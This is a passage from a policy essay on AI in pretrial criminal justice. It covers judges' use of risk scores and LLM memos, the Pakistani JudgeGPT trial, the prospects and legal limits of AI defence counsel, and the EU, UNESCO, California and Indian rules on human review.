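Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who received cases more or less at random. *Man and machine* reports that some of these judges did better than the algorithm when they used their own judgment. The researchers then collected details that the algorithm lacked, to see which ones the judges had reacted to. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict future trouble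 particularly well.

If Daniel had recently moved from the next state, one judge might jail him because of the move while another ignored it. Both would be using the human discretion that is supposed to protect him. The sample is small, but the study suggests that what a judge knows and notices matters more than whether the judge feels free to disagree.

A study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, also covered in the review, gives more reason for caution about overrides. It examined a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify people who could safely avoid prison. Judges departed from the tool's advice in predictable ways. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than it recommended, but Black defendants got longer ones. A rule that protects judges' freedom to overrule such a tool protects both the lenient departures and the harsher ones.

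The tool's influence in Virginia also shrank over the years. Stevenson found a similar pattern in an earlier study of Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider risk scores before setting bail. Bail practice changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Eric Atstupenas fears that police officers will do the opposite and come to trust AI drafts after seeing many good ones.

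The review therefore finds no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and it concludes that fears of automation bias in court have been overdone so far. That is a fair reading of the studies it covers, but they test only a few tools, almost all in the United States. The review also says little is known about how judges' responses vary with working conditions. Research in other fields suggests that people's reliance on automated advice depends partly on their workload. The published results from Dane County and Utah don't compare rushed judges with unhurried ones, so they can't show how judges use risk scores when they have only 54 seconds.

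Judges may also defer more to people than to scores. A 1975 study of bail decisions found that judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true in some courts, software could influence bail without advising the judge, by changing what the prosecutor recommends. The judge would then hear that recommendation as a human opinion.

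### From a number to a draft ruling

A language model can give the judge much more than a number. For Daniel, it might write a page that summarises the arrest, discusses his missed court date and recommends cash bail. Research on how judges respond to risk scores is a poor guide to how a judge would react to that page.

A score leaves the reasoning to the judge, who knows that it does not account for the phone call or the job interview. The memo also supplies the reasoning and may appear to cover everything. Judges might also read it instead of the file. The Utah judges could read the officer's own words when they disagreed with the tool, but a judge who reads only an AI summary would have less basis for disagreeing.

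Rejecting a draft order also takes more work than rejecting a score, because the judge has to rewrite the reasons. Nathan Hochman's worry about ready-made rulings is therefore more justified than the trials of risk scores might suggest.

A memo is safer than a score in one respect, if the judge has time to ask questions. A judge who reads that Daniel "has a history of fleeing justice" can ask what that is based on and learn that it was one traffic ticket. A score of 4 gives the judge much less to question.

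Judges are already using language models, though surveys measure how many use them and not how far they trust them. Of the 502 federal judges chosen at random for a Northwestern University survey, 112 replied, according to LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). In Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026), one of the researchers says that the random sample is a good foundation for conclusions about federal judges as a whole. That claim is weakened because nearly four in five didn't reply, and judges who are interested in AI may have been more willing to. The survey also covers only federal judges, while most first hearings take place in state and local courts.

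*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested the models themselves for biases such as the halo effect, in which a person's prestige improves other people's opinion of them on unrelated matters. It gave several models invented court cases adapted from psychological experiments. The results hint that models could be modestly fairer than people in some respects. But they varied between models and between runs of the same model, and the paper advises against using models to assist judges yet. No judges took part, so the study can't show whether a judge would notice a biased memo.

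### Pakistan's experiment with JudgeGPT

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with real judges, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and laws. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. 1,197 judges got the assistant and a course on how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

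Judges who took the specific course used the tool about four times as much as those who had access but only general training. They also shifted towards tasks such as improving or summarising a text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* adds that about a fifth of requests were for the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. Trained judges were more likely to decide the case themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons, as Sir Colin Birss did in 2023.

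Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. The researchers estimate that a district with a typical share of them resolved 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3 percent above the average. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have led to more rulings that people wanted to challenge.

This is good evidence that AI can help a court get through more work, but weaker evidence that the rulings were right, because people often have reasons not to appeal a bad decision, including the cost. To measure the quality of written opinions, the researchers had a GPT model compare texts that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment. Two experienced lawyers agreed with the model's choice about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the judges submitted the opinions as part of their course and may have picked their better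 ones.

More importantly for Daniel, Mehmood and colleagues didn't deliberately give judges wrong advice to see who would catch it, or limit the time judges had for each decision. Pakistan's trial judges average 115 decisions a month, but Judge Riesen in Oklahoma County hears almost three times as many cases in a week.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges under a strict time limit catch mistakes in an AI memo or draft ruling. Utah's online system would be a good place to run one, because judges there already decide from electronic files. Researchers could plant mistakes in memos about old cases, as in the test suggested for prosecutors, and record whether the judges open the officer's statement.

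### What the evidence means for the three views

People who want AI to prepare cases can cite faster work in Pakistan and fewer cash bail orders in Utah. They can't yet promise more accurate release decisions, because the Dane County judge's decisions were no more accurate with the tool's advice. The trials give no general support to the bolder proposal that a machine should decide routine cases. If judges had always followed the same tool, they would have ordered cash bail more often in Dane County and far less often in Utah. That might have been an improvement in Utah, but nobody knows how many of the additional people released would have missed court or committed a crime.

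The trials offer some reassurance to people who think a human must decide, because judges kept their own view of most cases even when they had only a short file and a recommendation. There is less support for the idea that a human will be more merciful than a machine. In Utah, the tool's recommendations would have spared defendants cash bail much more often than the judges' decisions did. Satterthwaite and Vos would probably answer that Daniel's right to a human judge doesn't depend on getting a lenient one, which is consistent but may not comfort him much if he has to stay in jail.

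The third view, that a signature doesn't protect the accused, is partly right. The evidence supports Green's deeper point that an official who is free to disagree with the machine won't necessarily correct its mistakes. The Dane County judge disagreed with the tool in about a quarter of cases even after seeing its advice, and the researchers couldn't show that those disagreements made the decisions more accurate. But supporters of this view also fear that people will approve whatever the machine suggests, and judges with risk scores plainly don't.

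To defend using an AI memo tool, a court would therefore have to test the memos with its own judges, at the speed they actually work. It can't rely on how often judges overrule risk scores. Until the court runs that test, Daniel's best protection against a misleading memo is probably someone in the courtroom who has read the file and can tell the judge what is missing.

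## Can an AI system serve as defence counsel?

A defence lawyer's job is to tell the judge what the file leaves out, but many American courts hold first hearings without one. Roughly half of US counties provide no defence counsel at bail hearings, according to *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings* by Anwar, Bushway and Engberg. This gap makes it attractive to use AI defence counsel, an AI system that advises or speaks for an accused person in place of a lawyer. A county could put such a system on a jail tablet, available at any hour to everyone the police bring in.

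### When the right to a lawyer begins

In 2002, police in Texas arrested Walter Rothgery for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, because a computer record wrongly listed a felony conviction. A magistrate set bail, and Rothgery posted a bond to get out. He asked for a free lawyer several times and didn't get one. Months later a grand jury indicted him, the police arrested him again, and he spent three weeks in jail because he couldn't afford the higher bail. He finally got a lawyer, who collected the paperwork showing that he had no felony conviction, and the case ended.

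In *Rothgery v. Gillespie County* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the right to counsel "attaches", or begins, at the first hearing. The ruling didn't require a lawyer to be present at that hearing. The state must appoint one within a reasonable time, and the accused is entitled to the lawyer's presence only at critical stages. The Court didn't decide whether the first hearing is a critical stage. In *Gerstein*, it had already held that a finding of probable cause isn't one. For decisions about release, no nationwide ruling has settled the question, according to *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2025).

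So Daniel Pruitt could have a right to a lawyer on Monday morning and still face the judge alone. His position is even weaker because his offence is minor. Under *Scott v. Illinois* (1979), a state can refuse to pay for a lawyer in a misdemeanour case if the court won't impose a jail sentence, even though Daniel may already be in jail waiting for the case to end.

Federal courts have a clearer rule. A statute and a rule of criminal procedure both require that people who can't afford a lawyer be given one from the initial appearance onwards. The Defender Services Office's *Defender Services Committee* reports that some federal district courts were still holding these hearings without defence lawyers, and that the judiciary's committee on defender services had to remind them of the requirement.

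More states now require counsel at a defendant's first appearance. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) once relied on a 2011 count in which ten states always provided it, ten never did, and thirty left it to their counties (NACDL's *Urging the Recognition of Right to Counsel at Initial Appearance*). The Deason Center's *Day One in Court* now lists 26 states that require it, while NACDL's court brief *Farella v. Anglin* (2025) puts the number at 27. Some counties have acted where their state hasn't. In September 2026, the ACLU of Texas released the first seven months of reports on a new programme for counsel at first appearances in Travis County, which includes Austin (Davidson 2026, *ACLU releases report on Travis new counsel first appearances*).

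These counts measure written rules, and courts don't always follow them. Arkansas is one of the Deason Center's 26 states.

### The case against Judge Anglin

In May 2022, police in Bentonville, Arkansas, arrested Abigail Farella. Two days later she appeared without a lawyer before Judge A.J. Anglin, who set bail at $10,000. Only then did he find that she was too poor to hire a lawyer and appoint a public defender for later hearings. She stayed in jail for more than five weeks. Another judge lifted the bail after her lawyer and a prosecutor agreed that a written promise to appear would be enough. Logan Murphy, whom the same department arrested the next month, went through the same sequence with bail of $40,000. According to Law360, the trial judge noted that in both cases bail was higher than the prosecutor had requested and came down once the defendant had a lawyer.

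Farella and Murphy sued on behalf of everyone in their position. The state's lawyer argued that the hearings were informal and weren't adversarial. The prosecution only made a one-sentence bail recommendation that Anglin could ignore, nobody cross-examined anyone, and a defendant could ask for lower bail later with a lawyer's help. According to Courthouse News' *Eighth Circuit probes right to counsel in Arkansas bail hearings*, the plaintiffs answered that a judge has to consider things only the defendant can supply, so a person without a lawyer must either stay silent and lose or speak and risk confessing. Pamela Metzger, whose Deason Center supported the plaintiffs, described a man whose charge rose from a misdemeanour to a felony at such a hearing with no lawyer there to object.

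In August 2024 a federal trial judge agreed that Anglin's bail decisions were a critical stage and ordered that poor defendants have lawyers when he made them. Anglin began appointing lawyers. According to the Deason Center, lawyers in the county reported more reasonable conditions of release. North Dakota passed a law guaranteeing counsel at first appearance, which has been in force since January 2026.

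The Eighth Circuit set aside that ruling on May 18, 2026, in *Farella v. Benton County District Court*. It held that Farella and Murphy lacked standing, meaning a legally sufficient stake in the case, because their hearings were already over when they sued and an order about future hearings couldn't undo the past ones. The court didn't decide whether a bail hearing is a critical stage. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, which ended the injunction.

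The judges contrasted this with *Riverside*, where the plaintiffs were still waiting for a probable cause finding when they sued. On that reasoning, a new challenger in Arkansas would probably have to sue between the arrest and the bail hearing. They would have a day or two to do so, while in jail and without a lawyer.

### How much difference an early lawyer makes

The best-known evidence comes from Pittsburgh, where the public defender's office could staff only some sessions of the bail court. Anwar, Bushway and Engberg compared people who appeared when a defender was there with similar people who appeared when none was. Those with a defender were 21 percent more likely to go home without having to pay bail and 10 percent less likely to be in jail three days later. They were no more likely to miss their next hearing.

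However, arrests for theft rose in the short term among people who had a defender. Anwar and colleagues calculate that a theft would have to be at least 8.5 times as costly as a day in detention to outweigh the benefit. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Positive Impact of Public Defenders* explains that the study couldn't follow people for long because the pandemic changed how the county handled cases. Earlier research on detention and rearrest followed people for two or three years.

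UAlbany's *Legal Representation at Initial Bail Hearings Linked to Lower Use of Cash* (2023) quotes a description of the Pittsburgh design as "akin to a randomized control trial". Naufal and colleagues ran two actual randomised trials in Texas, in Hays and Potter counties, and found smaller effects. Lawyers attended the daily hearings on days chosen at random in advance, for a year in each county between 2020 and 2021. The trials included everyone who came before the magistrate, regardless of charge or financial means. Lawyers lowered bail amounts and changed the type of bail in one of the counties, but had limited effects on whether people got out before trial or were arrested again.

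These results give reason to doubt the more enthusiastic claims for early counsel, but they may also reflect how little a lawyer could do in those hearings. Magistrates worked mainly from the police statement, had no criminal histories and barely spoke to defendants. Neither county had a public defender's office at the time. A lawyer who arrives knowing nothing about Daniel can ask for lower bail but can't tell the judge about the job interview.

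*Changing the Initial Appearance Process in Three Sites* (Magnuson, Joplin and colleagues, 2025), a study of three places where defenders changed their preparation, is consistent with this explanation. In Cook County, Illinois, and Multnomah County, Oregon, someone from the defence side interviewed people in jail before their first hearing. In Lucas County, Ohio, this happened between the first and second hearings. The researchers describe promising signs of less cash bail, fewer restrictions on release and smaller racial gaps, and they call lawyers necessary but not sufficient. The study drew on court and jail records, interviews and observation, and didn't randomly assign anyone, so other changes in those courts may explain some of the improvement.

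Lawyers did the interviews in Multnomah County, but in Cook and Lucas counties case managers collected the information and a lawyer then used it in court. If case managers can collect this information, software might be able to collect some of it too. The researchers nevertheless recommend that a lawyer lead at least part of the interview.

### The first hour, task by task

A fair test compares an AI system with the help defendants actually get. According to J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, defendants often meet their public defender for the first time at the hearing and have a few minutes to talk, while the defender handles ten to twenty people in the session. The table assumes a capable current system on a jail tablet. Nobody has published a trial of such a system, so the table's last column is a judgment based on the law and evidence in this section.

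| Task | What it means for Daniel | Could an AI system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Ask about his job, his aunt and the missed court date | Mostly, and in many languages, but it may not notice that he is ill or frightened |
| Conflict check | Make sure his lawyer doesn't also represent the store guard | It can search for names but can't owe him loyalty as a lawyer does |
| Confidential advice | Explain theft and hear his side in private | It can explain the law but can't promise that the talk is privileged |
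| Verify his ties | Call the aunt and the employer | It could call them, but somebody must vouch to the judge for the answers |
| Argue for release | Answer the prosecutor in court | It can write him a script but has no right to address the judge |
| Warn him | Tell him not to discuss the tie or plead guilty yet | Yes, and as often as he needs to hear it |

The strongest case for using software is to give the warning. Daniel wants to explain himself, and a guilty plea to a minor charge can harm him later in ways he doesn't expect. In some places people without lawyers can plead guilty at the first hearing, and NACDL says courts sometimes encourage it. A system that told him three times to talk about his job and leave out the tie would do him some good without needing to know much about his case.

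Arguing for release is harder than reading out a script. Colbert (2020), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, says that release often depends on a lawyer's ability to present verified information, rebut the prosecutor and put earlier convictions in context. If the prosecutor brings up the missed court date, a lawyer can explain it at once. Daniel could do that himself if the software had prepared him, but he would have to recognise when to speak, and do so in front of a judge who may have 59 other cases.

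A judge would also have reason to trust an AI system's report of a call less than a lawyer's. A lawyer who tells the judge that she has spoken to the aunt risks her licence if she is lying. An AI system faces no such penalty, and language models are known to invent things. A human could fix this by checking the call and signing the report, but the county would then have to pay for that person's time.

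### What Daniel tells the machine

The interview conflicts with the warning. The system has to ask Daniel what happened in order to help him, but his answers may be evidence.

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude to work through his possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could see those results. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's talks with a lawyer secret, didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. The protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff didn't rule out a different result where a lawyer directs the client to use the tool.

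Heppner used a chatbot in addition to his lawyers, but Daniel would have only the chatbot. If he types that he noticed the tie just before he reached the doors, the prosecutor could request the log and use that sentence to prove intent. One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a county could buy a system with much stricter terms than a consumer product. But stricter terms would address only one of Rakoff's reasons, since the system still wouldn't be a lawyer. A legislature could create a new privilege for these conversations. Until it does, the safest AI adviser would be one that doesn't let defendants discuss the offence, which rules out much of a defender's work.

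### No licence, and no robot lawyer

American states let only licensed lawyers represent other people in court. A lawyer has to pass an examination and a character check, and can lose the licence for dishonesty or neglect. In *Wheat v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court treated it as settled that someone outside the bar can't represent another person in court, however persuasive they are. Software has no licence, so it can't represent a defendant or be disciplined in this way. Daniel can still use it if he represents himself, which *Faretta v. California* (1975) gives defendants a right to do.

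The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023, its founder planned to have a defendant in a traffic case repeat what an AI told him through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after warnings that he could be prosecuted for practising law without a licence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later accused the company of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to an order, made final in February 2025, that required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

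The FTC's order concerns advertising and doesn't forbid AI legal help. A company with good test results could make the claim that DoNotPay couldn't support. The licensing rules are a bigger obstacle, though a state could change them by statute. Whether the Constitution would let a state count the software as "counsel" is a separate question.

### Bad counsel or no counsel?

Suppose a state did so, and Daniel, with only an AI adviser, stayed in jail and was later convicted. His appeal would depend heavily on which of two 1984 Supreme Court decisions applied.

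Under *Strickland v. Washington*, a defendant who claims that their lawyer was ineffective must prove that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the lawyer's mistakes. Defendants usually lose under this test. *United States v. Cronic*, decided the same day, removes the second requirement in extreme situations. If the accused had no counsel at a critical stage, or had counsel in name only, the court presumes harm to the defence.

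A state would argue that *Strickland* applies because Daniel did have help, so the court should ask whether the advice was good. The facts of *Cronic* support this argument. The defendant there faced a complex fraud trial with a young real estate lawyer who had 25 days to prepare, and the Court still refused to presume harm, because it wanted to know what the lawyer had done wrong. If a lawyer's inexperience isn't enough to presume harm, the state could ask why a well-tested system that is more reliable on the bail statute than most lawyers should be treated as no counsel at all.

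Daniel's new lawyer would answer that *Strickland* is a test for lawyers, and that Daniel never had one. In *Solina v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction because the man who defended the case had posed as a lawyer without ever being admitted to the bar. The court did not consider how well he had performed. Judges are more forgiving when a lawyer's licence has lapsed over something like unpaid fees, because that person did once qualify. An AI system is much closer to the impostor in *Solina* because it never qualified, although everybody in Daniel's case knew it wasn't a lawyer.

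The second argument is stronger under current law. Under *Strickland*, courts measure performance against lawyers' professional norms, including loyalty to the client and confidentiality. Software that can't owe those duties can't meet the norms, however capable it is. A court that wanted to use *Strickland* would first have to create norms for AI systems.

But *Cronic* might not help Daniel much, because it applies only at critical stages. If a court decided that his first hearing wasn't one, the Constitution wouldn't require counsel there, and the county could give him an AI adviser or nobody. Even a finding that it was a critical stage might not be enough. In *Coleman v. Alabama* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a preliminary hearing is a critical stage but sent the case back for the state's courts to consider whether the lack of a lawyer had been harmless. Appeals like these also come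 after a conviction. Farella eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for time she had already served, and no later ruling about counsel could have given her back the five weeks.

A lawyer who uses AI carelessly is an easier case, because a court can hold the lawyer to the ordinary standard. After AI-made errors in one criminal case, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit appointed new counsel for the defendant. That remedy works because a second lawyer looks at the case afresh. It is less clear what a court should do when the software itself is the adviser, since another session with the same system could easily repeat the mistake.

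### Tools that defenders control

Public defenders have been adopting AI to help with their own work. Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton University worked with New Jersey's public defender office to build a search tool for its lawyers. A defender types a legal question, and the tool searches thousands of the office's appeal briefs and hundreds of other internal documents and returns the most relevant ones. The lawyer then reads material that colleagues wrote and the office already trusts. The tool runs on the state's computer systems, so the questions don't go to an outside chatbot company.

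Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, also interviewed 17 defenders. The defenders worried that AI would invent cases, reason poorly about the law, miss differences between states' laws, and put confidentiality at risk. A small pilot with a defender office confirmed these concerns. The defenders wanted help finding things in large amounts of evidence, such as the relevant moments in body-camera video. One defender said that "clients have a right to counsel, not to machines", and Stammbach and Henderson say they are far from wanting to automate the job.

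Los Angeles defenders also use AI tools that their office controls. This arrangement reduces most of the problems with AI counsel, because the lawyer is licensed, owes the client a duty of loyalty and can address the judge. Rakoff's ruling leaves more room for confidentiality when a lawyer directs the use of the tool. The lawyer is also responsible for checking for anything the software misses.

Jennifer Sellitti, a New Jersey public defender, says her office's search tool gives lawyers more time face to face with clients. This is one office's account of its own project, and it includes no figures for hours saved or people released. A search tool also can't help defendants in a county that doesn't send a lawyer to the hearing.

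### When the alternative is nobody

Farella's hearing is the hardest case for anyone who rejects AI counsel. She had been in jail for two days, knew nothing about Arkansas's bail rules, and got a public defender only after the judge had set an amount she couldn't pay. Before the hearing, an AI adviser on a tablet could have told her what the judge would consider, helped her write down her address, her income and the name of someone who would vouch for her, and advised her not to discuss the theft. The next morning, it could have drafted a request to lower the bail. She got none of this help, though it doesn't require great legal skill. Satterthwaite insists on human lawyers, but that wouldn't have provided her with one in Benton County that day.

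It probably would have helped her if the conversation was secret and the advice was right, but how much is uncertain. Real lawyers had limited effects on release in Hays and Potter counties, so a defendant reading from a tablet might well have less. An advocate of AI counsel could reply that a cheap substitute loses little at hearings where lawyers make so little difference, though the Pittsburgh results suggest that lawyers can make a real difference in other courts. Engberg, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, points out in Arnold Ventures' *As Calls for Bail Reform Ring Nationwide* that written recommendations to judges have mostly failed to reduce cash bail because judges can ignore them. Judges may find a script read from a tablet just as easy to ignore.

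The main objection to AI advisers is that they could help current defendants but keep later ones from getting lawyers. Benton County began providing lawyers because two people could show a court that they had appeared without one, and North Dakota's legislature acted after they won. If each of them had had an AI adviser, the county would have said that defendants no longer appeared without help. The trial judge might have been less troubled, and a legislator with a tight budget could have cited the AI advisers when asked for more defenders.

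That prediction is plausible but unproven. Pressure hasn't worked quickly either. Eighteen years after *Rothgery*, many counties still send no lawyer. It is also hard to tell a woman in a cell that she must go without help to keep pressure on her county. If both sides are partly right, the sensible course is to allow AI help but not count it towards the county's duty to provide a lawyer. The court record would still list the defendant as having no lawyer, the judge would still explain everything, and the deadline for appointing a human lawyer would keep running. Lawyers could then still bring a case like Farella's on the same facts.

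An AI adviser can also leave a defendant worse off than having no adviser. A defendant who confesses to it before the hearing may lose the case, which is worse than losing the chance to argue for release by staying silent. A judge may also skip explaining the charge, especially in a one-minute hearing, if they believe the software has already done so. To test whether its system helps, a county could copy the Texas design and offer the system on randomly chosen days, with lawyers on some of the others. Before any defendant used the system, the county would need a legal guarantee that the conversations would stay secret.

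### Assigning the system automatically

Offering Daniel an AI adviser is different from making it his counsel by default. Under automatic assignment, which is still only a proposal, the jail would book Daniel, the software would open an account for him, and the court's record would show that he has representation, all without anyone asking him anything.

**Consent.** A defendant can give up the right to a lawyer, but a judge has to make sure that the choice is knowing and voluntary. Tapping "I agree" on a jail tablet shouldn't count. Daniel would need to understand that the system isn't a lawyer, that a prosecutor might obtain what he tells it, and how soon a human lawyer could see him. If he would have to wait days for one, his agreement means very little.

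Defendants should be able to refuse an AI adviser without being penalised. If refusing puts them at the back of the queue, or if the judge can see that they "declined representation", many will accept whatever appears on the screen. Magnuson and colleagues recommend that defenders' early interview programmes keep participation confidential from judges, and the same rule would suit an AI adviser. Defendants who refuse should get a human lawyer, or at least keep all their existing rights.

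Defence software would be only as independent as its buyer and maker allow. The state pays public defenders but doesn't direct their work, and in *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981) the Supreme Court relied on that independence when it held that a public defender isn't acting for the state while defending a client. If the sheriff buys the software along with the jail's phone service, the people holding Daniel would choose who could read his conversations with it. If the court buys it, somebody could change its instructions so that it mentioned more often that a guilty plea would get him home tonight, and he would have no way of knowing. The supplier might also sell charging software to the prosecutor, and both sides could then overlook the same things.

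The public defender's office is therefore the only suitable owner. It could use automatic assignment to bring a lawyer in sooner. When the jail books Daniel, the office's system could check for conflicts, request the police report and the recording, ask him about his job and family but not about the tie, and give a defender the answers before the hearing. Cook County's case managers already conduct such interviews. The defender would then have a few minutes with Daniel and wouldn't need to spend them collecting basic details such as the spelling of his aunt's name.

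## Which rules and designs would make human review real?

The prosecutor, the judge and the public defender could each catch a wrong charge against Daniel Pruitt if the defender has the recording before the hearing. But three checks add little over one if all three people make the same mistakes.

### Six wrong charges or twenty-five

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 charges are wrong, and the prosecutor, the judge and the defender would each catch half of the wrong ones and get them corrected. If they check independently, the prosecutor misses 25, the judge misses half of those, and the defender misses half of what is left. That leaves about six wrong charges (50 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 6.25).

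Now suppose all three rely on the same AI summary, which leaves out the facts that would have exposed 25 of the errors. Each person still catches half the errors, but they all catch the same ones, so 25 wrong charges survive and the judge and the defender have added nothing. A county that tested the three people separately wouldn't notice, because each would score 50 percent whether or not they all caught the same errors.

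Review would catch many more errors if one of the three people stopped relying on the summary, but adding a fourth person who reads it wouldn't help. If the defender works from the recordings and catches half of the errors that the other two miss, only 12 or 13 remain.

Six is an optimistic figure even without AI, because some errors are hard for anyone to see and all three people already depend on the police report. Where no defence lawyer attends the hearing, two independent checks would let 12 or 13 errors through. The calculation also leaves out the 950 correct charges, some of which a reviewer might change for the worse.

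Shared suppliers are a risk for the same reason. If one company sold the county its charging software, the court's AI clerk and the defender's search tool, a fault in its transcription of noisy recordings could mislead the prosecutor, the judge and the defender. Buying from three companies only partly reduces this risk, because different products often run on the same language models. Even unrelated products would miss a phone call that the officer left out if they all relied on the officer's report. A county should therefore check which records each tool uses before considering who made it.

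Harris County's old bail practice suggests that a second check can add little when it starts from an earlier answer. Hearing officers mostly kept the bail amounts on the county's schedule, and a judge reviewed the amounts one business day later. Smith (2026) reports in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* that judges changed them in fewer than 1 percent of misdemeanour cases. The trial court concluded that neither the hearing officers nor the judges were assessing people individually, though the amounts may usually have been right.

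### What the EU, UNESCO and California require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties to test, document and oversee AI systems used for "high-risk" purposes. These include helping a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence, and a system that drafts small-claims decisions, which is too close to the decision itself to qualify for an exception. An AI clerk that drafted detention orders would very probably be high-risk too.

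Prosecutors fall under a separate part of the list, on law enforcement, which covers particular uses such as judging how reliable evidence is. It doesn't mention software that only recommends which offence to charge. Such software might still be covered, depending on how it works and perhaps on whether the country treats its prosecutors as judicial authorities.

Under *Article 14* of the Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in more detail, this includes enabling those people to understand the system's limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. That is sensible, but a prosecutor with ninety seconds for a file, working to a quota the company doesn't set, can be aware of automation bias and still have no time to open the recording. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly finds that the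 law's focus on the companies that provide AI doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

The strictest clause of *Article 14* covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This comes close to the independence assumed in the calculation, although the same bad photograph could mislead both people. But the clause doesn't apply to charging recommendations, and EU or national law can waive it for policing where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

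The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses discussed here. National regulators will then enforce them but may not interfere with judges' work in deciding cases.

In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, launched guidelines for using AI in courts. They contain 15 principles and recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* lists meaningful human oversight and auditability among their aims. Saad's commentary, *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts*, interprets them as ruling out AI that recommends outcomes or suggests how to weigh evidence, even if a judge signs the result. That would include a memo recommending cash bail for Daniel. But the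 guidelines are not binding, and they are mainly useful as a model for countries writing their own rules.

California's Rule of Court 10.430 requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must keep confidential information out of public chatbots and require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI output. It covers court staff, and judges when they aren't deciding cases. Under a separate advisory standard, judges should also verify AI output in their decisions. Neither the rule nor the standard applies to prosecutors, so neither would have governed how the Nevada County district attorney's office prepared its briefs.

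### India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would go much further. The court published the draft for comment in June, and India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, was still calling it a draft on October 1, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Even a final version wouldn't apply everywhere at once, because the chief justice of each High Court would choose the starting date for the courts below it, as The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains.

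The draft would ban courts from using AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, or to assess whether someone should get bail. No authority could relax that ban. The ban would protect Daniel from a misleading score, but it would probably also rule out the tool that let some people in Utah avoid cash bail.

The draft's rules on human review are weaker than its language about "human primacy" suggests. Officers must take "reasonable care" to verify AI output before using it, but the responsible officer can skip verification by recording reasons in writing. An officer with sixty cases in a morning could record the same reason every day. A judge would still have to evaluate AI output independently when deciding a case, though it is hard to evaluate a summary that nobody has checked. The draft also presumes that courts should adopt AI, so a court that refuses a tool has to give its reasons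 in writing.

The disclosure rules are better. A party who uses AI to prepare a document must declare it, and the court can ask which system the party used, how much it contributed and how its output was checked. The Arizona commissioner who couldn't tell how much of a police report AI had written could have used that power. The rules would cover a prosecutor's AI-assisted filing, but not a charging recommendation that stays inside the prosecutor's office.

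Someone harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the system, but that court would be judging its own conduct. The draft regulations don't specify what it must order. Mrudula and Harikrishnan, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, criticise the draft's undefined consequences and excessive discretion. The exception to verification is a good example of that discretion.

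Some Indian High Courts have already restricted judges' use of AI. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Gujarat High Court banned AI from judicial reasoning, the drafting of orders and decisions on bail. The High Court for Punjab and Haryana told judges not to use AI for judgments or legal research and warned that breaches "would invite action", according to News Arena India. A ban prevents AI drafts from swaying judges who obey it, but it doesn't give them more time to read the file.

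| Rules | Do they cover prosecutors? | Time or evidence needed for review | Who can enforce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | For listed uses | No set time; the reviewer must be able to understand the system | National regulators |
| UNESCO guidelines | No | General principles | Nobody |
| California court rules | No | "Reasonable steps" to verify | Each court; the standard for judges is advisory |
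| India's draft | Only for what they file in court | No set time; "reasonable care", with an exception | Court committees, and harmed parties for prohibited uses |

None of the four specifies how many minutes a reviewer needs or whether the reviewer must look at the original evidence. A county that wanted better review would have to decide both itself.

### Guaranteeing time without filling the jail

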